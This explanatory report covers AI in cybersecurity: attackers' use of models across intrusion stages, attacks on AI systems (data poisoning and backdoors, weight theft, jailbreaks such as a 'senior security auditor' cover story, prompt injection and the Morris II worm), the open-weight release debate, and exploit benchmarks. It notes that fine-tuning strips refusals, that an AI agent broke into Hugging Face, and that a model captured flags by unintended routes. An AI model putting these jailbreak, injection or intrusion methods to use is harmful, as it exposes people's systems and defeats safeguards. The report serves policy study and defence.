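# AI and cybersecurity: models as tools of attack, models as targets, and what changes when anyone can download the weights

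## How AI models attack, how they are attacked, and what downloadable weights are

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and data from unauthorized access. A capable AI model can help an attacker break into a system. Attackers also have reason to target the models themselves, because companies now connect them to their email, files and code.

Both problems differ depending on whether the public can download the model's weights. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with the model's code they are enough to run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them and modify them.

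Much of the worry concerns agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. Besides explaining how a flaw works, as a chatbot can, an agent can try to exploit it on a live machine, read the error message and try again.

### The steps of an intrusion

Security specialists describe a break-in as a sequence of stages, because an attacker usually has to finish one before starting the next. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a standard database of attackers' methods called ATT&CK, which has 14 stages. Five are enough to describe a typical data theft: finding a target, getting in, gaining privileges, moving through the network and taking data.

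*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts the activity of 832 accounts by ATT&CK stage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned these accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so its percentages describe what a selection of caught Claude users wanted help with, not shares of all attacks.

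To find a target, an attacker mostly reads, collecting names, job titles, suppliers and details of the software that an organisation exposes to the internet. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives several examples of attackers using AI models for this work. Some asked for organisation charts of finance, security and personnel departments, which help them write convincing emails to people with administrator rights. One asked for the make and model of a particular victim's computer. Another, with suspected ties to China, used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm. The agents switched between scanning tools depending on what they had found so far, and automatically checked whether the weaknesses they found were real.

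Attackers often get in by ordinary means, such as a stolen password or an employee who clicks on a link in a fake email. The technical way in is through a vulnerability, a flaw that someone can abuse. An exploit is a working method of abusing it. Someone can know about a vulnerability and still be far from having code that reliably exploits it.

A zero-day is a flaw with no published fix, though some writers use the term only for flaws unknown to the software's maker. In May 2026 Google's analysts described the first zero-day exploit that they believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit, a script, bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source administration tool, although the attacker needed a valid password first. The evidence for AI was circumstantial but fairly good, since the script was full of tutorial-style comments and included an invented severity score.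 The flaw was a logic error. A programmer had written in an exception that trusted something it should not have. A fuzzer, which looks for bugs by feeding software malformed input, would miss this kind of flaw because it doesn't cause a crash. A model that reads the code can detect that the exception contradicts the purpose of the login check.

An N-day is a software flaw with a published fix that not everyone has installed. N-days are easier to exploit because anyone can compare the code before and after the patch to help find the flaw. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming publicly visible and its reaching users. During that time, anyone who can work backwards from the fix can attack them. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system, named exploit_agent by Google's analysts, that does this around the clock.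 It compares versions of widely used software, infers the flaw behind each fix, drafts an exploit and runs it. However, exploits produced quickly may not work. After two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, were patched on October 21, 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most of them did not work, and AI had probably written them.

Anyone can read the source code of both the administration tool and PHP, which makes a model's task easier. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cautions that test results on source code do not reliably carry over to systems whose code the attacker cannot see.

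An attacker who breaks into a system usually has only the limited rights of the compromised account or program. Privilege escalation means gaining an administrator's rights, for instance through a careless setting, a second vulnerability or a password left on the machine. A model can search the configuration and suggest possible ways to do this, or try them if it is running as an agent. Guru and colleagues report that 22.5% of the banned accounts used Claude for privilege escalation and "impact", the stage at which an attacker damages or locks systems, compared with 67% that used it to develop malware.

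Lateral movement means going from the first machine to others on the network in search of the one the attacker wants. Here the share drops to 6.5%, or 54 accounts. A likely reason is that attackers cannot prepare this work in advance, because every machine responds differently and the next move depends on the response. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems broke down on long attack sequences in several ways, including running irrelevant commands, losing track of the state of the operation and failing to recover from simple errors. The 54 accounts had a higher average risk score, though, at 56.4 on Anthropic's 100-point scale, against 46.8 for all accounts.

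The last step is to find the valuable files, pack them and send them out. About 56% of the accounts used Claude for collecting data from the machines themselves. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case in which attackers used agents to compromise a cloud resource and then to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details, all in less than six hours. Attackers try to hide throughout an intrusion, and users of 84% of the accounts asked Claude for help with evading detection.

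Researchers test whether a model can carry out the steps of an attack in sequence on a cyber range, a simulated computer network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network. The goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and includes credential theft, lateral movement and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Researchers score each run by the milestones it reaches, so they can measure partial progress when a model doesn't finish.

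Until recently, people strung together the steps of real-world attacks. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully automated attack in the real world. In November, Google's analysts reported what they believe is the first, the operation built around exploit_agent. It seems to have targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. According to Otto, the tools were noisy and left plenty of traces. They also combined leading models with locally hosted ones. A locally hosted model runs on hardware its user controls, so no AI company can see or refuse the requests.

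How much a model helps an attacker depends on what was holding the attacker back. A group that already writes good malware gains little from a model that writes malware, while a beginner may gain a great deal. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, recommends looking for the bottleneck steps and concentrating safeguards there. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than without it. Marginal risk is the harm a model's release adds beyond what attackers could already do with existing tools. Most of the Forum's member companies also treat full automation as a threshold for extra precautions, and nearly all treat the discovery of zero-days as one.

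### The parts of an AI system and the attacks on them

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that reads incoming email, searches shared files and sends replies. The model is only one part of that system, and each part can be attacked in its own way.

Someone who slips material into a model's training data can poison the model, perhaps leaving a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Researchers have deliberately trained simple hidden objectives into models. When Bengio and colleagues reviewed the evidence, it was still an open question whether an outsider could do the same to a commercial model.

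The weights of a closed model are a target for theft because a thief would have the whole model and could remove its protections. No such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. A slower method is model extraction, in which an attacker sends a closed model many questions through its ordinary service and uses the answers to build an imitation. Google saw these attempts increase, according to iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state-backed hackers in late 2025*. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so there is no need to steal it, but people who download a copy that someone else has altered are at risk.

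The serving software loads the weights, takes in requests and returns answers. Like any software, it has vulnerabilities. It also depends on components from many suppliers, so an attacker can compromise a component and wait for victims to install it, which is called a supply-chain attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group has tracked a criminal group known as TeamPCP that targets AI software this way. Attackers then tried to move from the AI software into the victims' wider networks, aiming to carry out ransomware attacks and extortion.

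An AI assistant takes instructions from the company that set it up and from the people who use it. Those instructions can include a jailbreak, which is a request worded to get the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Safeguards are measures against misuse, such as trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, monitoring and account bans. A jailbreak can be as simple as a cover story. For example, Google's analysts saw one hacking group tell the Gemini model to act as a senior security auditor.

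The tools in this example are the file search and the email account. An attacker who steers the model can use its permissions, and so can cause harmful actions as well as bad answers. An assistant that can only draft replies is a much less attractive target than one that can send them.

Finally, outside content is everything the assistant reads that neither the company nor its staff wrote. It exposes the assistant to prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in a web page or an email. These attacks have come to resemble ordinary intrusions. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) traces the change from two- or three-stage attacks in 2023 to demonstrations such as Morris II in March 2024. Morris II was a worm that entered through email, remained in the stored messages and copied itself onward.

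With a closed model, the provider protects the training data, the weights and the serving software, while the customer manages the risks from tools and outside content. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines also has to protect the serving software and decide whether to trust the weights file.

### The range of access

Developers have many options between keeping a model private and publishing everything. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the critical boundary at the point where the public can download the weights. The developer then loses all remaining control over the model in use.

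| Access | Who can monitor use | Who controls updates | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service open to the public | The developer | The developer, for every user at once | The developer, for one account or for everyone |
| Vetted access | The developer, which also knows more about who the users are | The developer | The developer |
| Downloadable weights | Only whoever runs each copy | Whoever runs each copy | Nobody, once copies have spread |
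| Weights, training data and code all published | Only whoever runs each copy | Whoever runs each copy | Nobody, once copies have spread |

Anthropic's practice, as Guru and colleagues described it in June 2026, illustrates the first two rows. The company bans accounts, and on its most capable models it blocks some requests as they arrive, such as those for ransomware or mass data theft. A Cyber Verification Program handles requests that both defenders and attackers might make, so that security professionals can continue their work. Under the name Project Glasswing, the company held its most capable model back from the public while it studied the model's offensive abilities.

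Providers of closed models can't fully control who uses them. Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers buying anonymous access through middlemen and registering accounts automatically, so a ban barely sets them back. But being able to cut off access is still useful. PROMPTSPY, an Android malware program, sent Gemini a description of the victim's screen and received back the places to tap. Google could respond by disabling the attacker's assets. Malware that contained its own model would escape that kind of response, but Bengio and colleagues judged current models too large for this.

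Filters, monitoring and account bans sit outside the weights, so they don't apply to someone running a downloaded model. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but the user can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of data to change its behaviour. If the developer discovers a problem, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users but not a motivated one who can find another copy. A company can also run an open-weight model behind its own service, with filters and monitoring, but a user blocked by those filters can run the weights elsewhere.

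A developer can release an "open-weight" model without publishing its training data or code. Bengio and colleagues class Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as open-weight, and list BLOOM separately as a model whose weights, data and code are all available under a licence that restricts its use. A company that downloads only the weights can test how the model behaves, but it cannot search the training data for poisoned examples.

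The open-closed lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Zhang cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that the lag is six months to a year. That estimate is for general ability, and the lag in hacking skill could be different. Controls on a closed model can keep an ability from unmonitored users only until an open-weight model matches it.

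### Kinds of evidence

Theoretical arguments can show what effects to expect from downloadable weights if certain assumptions hold. Benchmarks and cyber ranges measure what a model can do under test conditions. They overstate its ability if the answers were in its training data, and understate it if the testers fail to draw out its full ability. Experiments can establish whether a given attack on a model works, or how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard. Measuring uplift, or how much a model improves what people can do, requires trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't. Misuse records show what attackers asked for, but only on monitored services, which leaves out most use of downloaded weights. A case report can prove that something has happened at least once. Finding out whether attacks became more common after a release requires data from before and after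 it, and any increase may have causes other than AI, including better detection.

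## Arguments about what changes when anyone can download the weights

A company that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once they are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as one of the defining features of the problem. Z.AI (also called Zhipu), the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, itself releases open-weight models, the GLM series.

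### The case against release

Someone with a private copy of a model has to remove its safeguards only once. Attackers also get around the controls on closed services, but they have to keep doing it, because every session gives the provider another chance to block a request or to spot a pattern and close the account.

Many attackers don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues sort potential users into four groups, from ordinary people who can only run existing tools to organisations with resources comparable to an AI developer's. Publishing the weights gives them to all four groups at once, and the more skilled can help the less skilled. If a professional team removes the safeguards and uploads the result, anyone able to run the original model can run the modified version.

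Licences do little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited it. The paper adds that safeguards can also disappear by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on harmless data may weaken its refusals without noticing, because standard tests often miss the change.

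One reply is that people who can download a model may not be able to run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators, or specialised AI chips, for running its Kimi K3 model. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that hardware limits most local users to small models that are weaker than the leading closed ones. The hardware requirement hinders a lone beginner more than a criminal group that can rent machines, but it also hinders a small hospital that wants to use the model for defence.

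Others think restricting access no longer works. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned about AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believe they can limit these abilities to benign users. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, also wants the debate to move on from denying attackers access.

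This is right about abilities that open-weight models already have, since nobody can withdraw GLM-5.2. It doesn't follow for abilities that only closed models have so far. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two closed models from April 2026 as among the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. A developer that has just made such a jump still has new abilities to withhold, at least for a while.

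### The case for release

Defenders often need to give a model the same material that an attacker would. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. Staff tried to use closed models to analyse the attacker's activity, which SC Media puts at more than 17,000 actions, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the attack data, and the credentials it mentioned, inside the company.

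A letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *when guardrails go wrong*, presents the episode as a clear example of open models making defence easier. It is a good example, but Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could run privately and that wouldn't refuse, and a developer could give such a model to vetted defenders without publishing it. Commey suggests this as one option for operators of critical infrastructure. The difficulty with vetting is that a volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of free software may never be approved.

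Cost is another argument for release, though a mixed one. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that people who run their own model avoid provider fees but pay for computing, engineering and checking the results. A cheap model that raises many false alarms can cost more overall, because somebody has to review each report. The paper describes open-weight models as more promising for parts of the work, such as initial filtering, drafting patches, or reading private code that a company can't send outside.

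A closed model can also become unavailable suddenly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1, according to an October 2026 Lawfare article on the government's de facto licensing of AI models. Any security team that relied on those models had to work without them for almost three weeks, whereas a government order can't switch off a copy that already runs on a defender's own machines. Zhipu timed the release of GLM-5.2 to 5:21 p.m., the time of day the order had reached Anthropic, according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026).

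Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders inspect them. Some research into how models work requires direct access to the weights, and testers can attack the model with the same tools real attackers would use. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) caution in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that published weights make scrutiny possible but don't guarantee that anyone will do it.

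They also expect open weights to reduce the danger of everyone depending on the same model, because people customise what they download. Tse and colleagues, by contrast, worry that if a few downloadable models underlie thousands of products, a flaw in one will spread to everything built on it. The outcome depends largely on how much people change the models. A company that only adjusts a chatbot's tone probably keeps the original model's security flaws.

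Both sides have money at stake. Closed developers protect their subscription income by restricting access. Open developers gain users and influence, while other people are harmed by misuse. In July 2026, Lawfare repeated a claim that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The claim came from a source that the news site Axios described as close to the Trump administration. These interests are a reason to check the factual claims that Anthropic and Zhipu each make about the other side, but they don't make either company's arguments wrong.

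### Marginal risk: a phishing email and a browser exploit

It is easy to show that a criminal could use an open-weight model for some harmful task. It is harder to show that the criminal couldn't have managed without it. Kapoor and colleagues built their framework for marginal risk around this comparison. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
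2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and judged six incomplete. A study of AI-written phishing, for example, did not deal with existing defences.

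Downloadable weights pose a low marginal risk for phishing, such as an email that tries to get an employee to open a fake invoice. Criminals wrote convincing emails long before language models, and filters in email services and operating systems can catch such messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. A model saves time and corrects the grammar, but downloadable weights add little compared with a closed model, because a provider has no obvious reason to refuse an innocent-looking request for a polite payment reminder.

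A different threat in step 1 can change the answer. Saxe worries that fine-tuned open-weight models could run long confidence scams with very little human supervision. Email filters don't help when the conversation is in a messaging app. A closed provider might notice months of fraud in one account and stop it, but nobody can notice it when the model runs on a private machine.

Few people can write an exploit that takes over a computer when its user opens a web page. Browsers isolate web pages from the rest of the machine, so an attacker usually has to find several flaws and combine them. Browser makers also pay outsiders to report flaws, and most browsers update themselves.

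In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models posed a low marginal risk in automated vulnerability detection. Attackers already had fuzzers and other free tools, and there was no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for vulnerabilities with open-weight models. Closed models offered limited protection, because people also look for vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons and a provider would struggle to tell those searches from malicious ones. Their judgement explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improvements in models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

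Those assumptions look weaker now. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, five months after Anthropic announced the first model able to build sophisticated ones. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but acknowledge that the model can also help defenders. Tse and colleagues call the release careful because vetted security partners tested the model before Zhipu published the weights. Both accounts can be true, since a careful release doesn't limit what people do with the weights afterwards.

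A model that helps write a browser exploit adds more marginal risk than one that helps write a phishing email, because criminals could already write plausible emails but few people have the skill to write a browser exploit. A closed provider is also more likely to recognise a request for a working exploit than a request for a payment reminder, even if it sometimes blocks a legitimate researcher.

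The result also depends on the baseline, which changes as new models are released. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the hacking risk of Beam, an open-weight model, as "Limited", partly because Beam adds nothing material compared with similar open-weight models. This comparison is sensible for one release, but if every developer compares its model with the last one published, each can report a small increase while the total risk grows. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% would together raise it by 63%. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

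Kapoor and colleagues also note that the framework provides no way to weigh added risk against added benefit, and that it covers only dangers somebody has already thought of. A score alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to publish.

### Who gains when both sides can look for flaws

A tool that finds flaws is useful to attackers and defenders alike, and one might expect the effects to cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show with a simple model that they needn't. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker's effort A finds A of them at random, and the defender's effort D finds D of them. Any flaw that the defender finds is no use to the attacker. The expected number of zero-days left for the attacker is then:

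zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

In a program with ten flaws, an attacker and a defender who search with equal effort might each find two. They have probably found different flaws, so the attacker has 1.6 zero-days on average. That average rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if each finds all ten. Because the number of flaws is finite, more searching helps the attacker at first but later helps the defender.

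Publishing a model that finds software flaws increases the effort both attackers and defenders put into searching for them. Whether this helps defenders depends partly on how thoroughly people have already searched the software. A major browser with a full-time security team has probably been searched more thoroughly than an old accounting package. Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis shows that defenders also benefit when the two sides find more of the same flaws, which might happen often if both run the same downloaded model.

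However, the model leaves out the patch gap. In the equation, a flaw is harmless as soon as the defender finds it, but in practice publishing the fix turns the flaw into an N-day. If defenders find many flaws in a short time and users patch slowly, attackers will have many N-days to exploit.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that this describes most companies better than the original theory does. It cites a UK government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. In the paper's view, many weakly defended companies have escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had more profitable targets. AI lowers the cost of each additional attack, and an attacker with a downloaded model can end up paying only for computing time.

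*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives reasons to doubt that defenders could stay safe by always having a better model than the attackers. A better model may not help where an ability inherently favours attack, or where performance is so close to its ceiling that the model can be only slightly better. An attacker who already has a working exploit for an unpatched machine doesn't need a better model. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests spending less effort on deciding which side the balance favours and more on shifting it towards defence. Faster patching is one way to do that.

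### A toy model of lag and patching

The open-closed lag gives defenders time only if they use it to patch. The following toy model uses invented numbers to show how the two interact. A closed model finds a batch of flaws and defenders begin to fix them. After a lag of L months, an open-weight model can find the same flaws, and attackers download it. If every unpatched flaw has the same chance of being fixed in any given month, and patching takes T months on average, then the share of flaws still open when the attackers arrive is:

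share unpatched = exp(−L/T)

With T at 3 months, a 10-month lag leaves 4% of the flaws open and a 5-month lag leaves 19%, about five times as many. Only the ratio of L to T matters, so halving the lag does no extra harm if defenders also patch twice as fast.

| How fast defenders patch | Still open after 5 months | Still open after 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months on average everywhere | 19% | 4% |
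| 6 months on average everywhere | 43% | 19% |
| 1 month on average for 80% of systems, 11 months for the other 20% | 13% | 8% |

The last row also averages 3 months, but it divides the systems into fast and slow patchers, as Murphy and Stone's account suggests doing. The longer lag now helps much less, reducing the share of open flaws from 13% to 8%, compared with 19% to 4% in the uniform version. Nearly all the remaining flaws belong to the slow patchers, who would need a far longer lag or someone else to patch for them.

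According to Commey, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking ability in July 2026. Actual patching times vary widely. The toy model also leaves out flaws that nobody found with the closed model and flaws in new code.

### Whom a delay holds back

The toy model assumes that all attackers wait for the open-weight release, but real attackers may steal a closed model, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign equivalent. Commey accounts for this in his model by giving each group its own random waiting time for an adequate substitute. In his illustrative example, the wait averages about 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 years for ordinary defenders.

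Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights immediately, and we compare the situation a year later with what would have happened otherwise. By then, 61% of sophisticated attackers would have found a substitute anyway, so release adds only 39% of the model's full usefulness to that group. Defenders gain 50%, and opportunistic attackers gain nearly 100% because they have hardly any other way to get such a model. On these numbers, release helps opportunistic attackers most and sophisticated attackers least. If defenders instead found substitutes faster than sophisticated attackers, release would help defenders least.

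Commey also derives the chance that a defender given early access finishes deploying protection before an attacker gets a substitute and before the public release. Here μ is the defender's deployment rate, λ is the attacker's rate of finding a substitute and τ is the length of the head start:

chance = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

With the toy model's 3-month patching time and Commey's figure for sophisticated attackers, this formula gives a 71% chance with a 5-month head start and 80% with 10 months, compared with 81% and 96% in the toy model. Even an unlimited head start would raise the chance to only 81%, because some attackers don't wait for the release.

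Commey then compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with default safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders a head start before release in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that a policy is right. Widening the range of assumptions raised permanent control's share to 32.3%. Minimal restrictions scored low because Commey assumed that removable safeguards still deter casual misusers, even though serious attackers strip them out.

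### What each side predicts

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long attackers wait, how much extra protection wider access provides, and how many attackers would depend on a public release. The two positions imply different answers to these questions and to several others that researchers can test.

| What to look at | Expected if the case against release is right | Expected if the case for release is right |
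|---|---|---|
| Removing safeguards | It is cheap and leaves the model's hacking ability intact, while closed safeguards mostly hold | It is costly, or closed safeguards fail about as often |
| Beginners | They complete attacks with an open-weight model that they could not complete with older tools | They gain little over older tools and web searches |
| Attackers' choice of model | They move to downloaded models when providers ban them, and succeed with them | They stay with closed services, or do as well without AI |
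| Defenders' choice of model | Closed or vetted access covers nearly all the useful defensive work | Defenders fix many flaws with open-weight models that closed services would not have helped them fix |
| Head starts | Most serious flaws have patches installed before an open-weight model catches up | Fixes reach few users in time, or attackers already have substitutes |
| Attacks after a release | Successful attacks rise beyond the earlier trend, mainly of kinds the new model is good at | They follow the earlier trend, or faster patching offsets the increase |

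Little recorded misuse of downloaded models would be consistent with both positions, because nobody monitors private copies. A single break-in with an open-weight model would also be weak evidence, unless there is reason to think the attacker would have failed without the model.

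## Tests of what the strongest models can attack

The strongest models are closed, so tests of them suggest what open-weight models may be able to do later. Testers often switch off a closed model's safeguards first, because refusals would hide what it can do. Results from such tests overstate what the public can get from the service. They are closer to what someone could do with a stolen copy, or with downloaded weights after removing the refusals.

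### Puzzles and crashes

The shortest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, a format that comes from hacking competitions. The model has to exploit a weakness in a small target to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, which a computer can check to score the attempt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, sorts its tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 tasks, of which 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge and eight call for ten or more years in the field. The model gets five attempts at each task. Each attempt can use up to 2.5 million tokens, which are short pieces of text, often words or parts of words.

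Before April 2025 no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, suggests that such puzzles may be approaching saturation, where the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. RAND also saw one model build on another model's progress against the same target, which saved time and money. Tests that start every run with a clean target can't detect this.

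A second kind of test, such as the CyberGym benchmark, uses known flaws in real software. The model has to produce a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw on demand and usually crashes the program. A crash proves that the flaw is reachable, but an attacker usually wants to take control of the program.

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. It helped find 22 in the Firefox browser, but when Anthropic asked it to write exploits, it succeeded in only two cases after several hundred attempts and about $4,000 in usage fees, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 helped uncover 22 Firefox vulnerabilities*. Those two exploits worked only because Anthropic had removed some of the browser's protections from the test environment, most importantly the sandbox, which limits the damage a compromised web page can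 do.

### From a crash to a working exploit

Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley designed ExploitBench to measure the steps between crashing a program and taking full control of it. It uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge. The model receives a vulnerable version and the patch, so it doesn't have to discover the flaw. Automatic checks test for 16 abilities in five tiers. The top tier is arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker likes inside the V8 process. The scoring software replays each exploit with memory arranged differently, so a model can't pass by copying an address that worked once.

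Each model gets six runs per flaw, each with up to 300 turns. In half of the runs, it gets extra prompts to keep going if it stops early or to finish if it is running out of turns. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it in the same setup, though one did so on two flaws when run with its own proprietary software. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's makers checked the transcripts.

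Counting the best of six runs is reasonable for an attacker who can practise in private, but a real target may allow only one attempt, so reliability matters too. The public exploits for one 2023 flaw worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote one that worked nearly every time, using an approach that Lee had discussed with an earlier exploit's author and dismissed as too complex.

The benchmark was difficult for only a few months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in September, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Goryachev, 2026). noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have seen discussions of the older flaws in its training data, or the recent flaws may be harder to exploit. Either way, the lower score is probably a better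 guide to how the model would do against a newly patched browser.

*ExploitGym* (2026) covers more software, with 898 tasks based on real flaws, including 185 in V8 and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into unauthorized code execution on a remote machine, then use its new privileges to fetch a flag. Testers can switch common defences on or off. In the baseline test, with the defences off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15.

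Those totals count only exploits of the intended flaw. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags in all, 69 of them by other means. Those 69 count as failures if the aim is to measure work on one particular flaw, but the model still broke in. GPT-6 Astra later scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 17.5% (157 tasks) for Mythos Preview, although a different time limit or different tools could explain part of the rise.

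Anthropic's SCONE-bench measures how much simulated money a model can take from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer funds. The updated version allows eight tries at each of 12 contracts that people exploited in 2026, after the training data of the tested models ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. The number of contracts exploited is more informative than the dollar figure because, with so few contracts, one that holds a lot of money can greatly change the total.

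### Anthropic's N-day study

An N-day is a vulnerability that already has a fix, so attackers need to exploit it before users install that fix. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly Claude models could build exploits from patches alone. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they turned off the safeguards on the company's public models for the test.

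The first part used 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Each model received the changed source code, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and a version of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access. A valid proof of concept had to crash the old version but not the new one. A valid exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript shouldn't be able to reach, again only on the old version. Each model had three attempts at each stage, with three million tokens per attempt.

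The second part used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, and was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. The models worked from the compiled files from before and after the patch, an automatic reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's short public advisory. They could test their attempts on a live Windows machine. They had to get from an ordinary user's rights to SYSTEM, the highest level of control. Each model again had three attempts per flaw.

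| Result | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: triggered the flaw (of 18) | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox: working exploit (of 18) | 8 | 2 |
| Windows: triggered the flaw (of 21) | 18 | 15 |
| Windows: full control (of 21) | 8 | 0 |

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 performed fairly similarly at triggering flaws but very differently at exploiting them. Mythos Preview was also more consistent. When Xiao and colleagues had each model try 50 times to trigger each of the 18 Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of them and Opus 4.8 on one.

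Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. These patches reached users in a release a median of 19 days after the fix became public. On Windows, producing the 18 crashes cost about $2,200 in usage fees, and the eight full exploits cost $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. Microsoft's Autopatch service, which is probably relatively fast, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

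The results also cast doubt on the common practice of using exploitability ratings to decide what to patch first. Microsoft had rated exploitation of 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely". Administrators who delay patches for low-rated flaws are relying on an estimate of what human attackers would bother to do.

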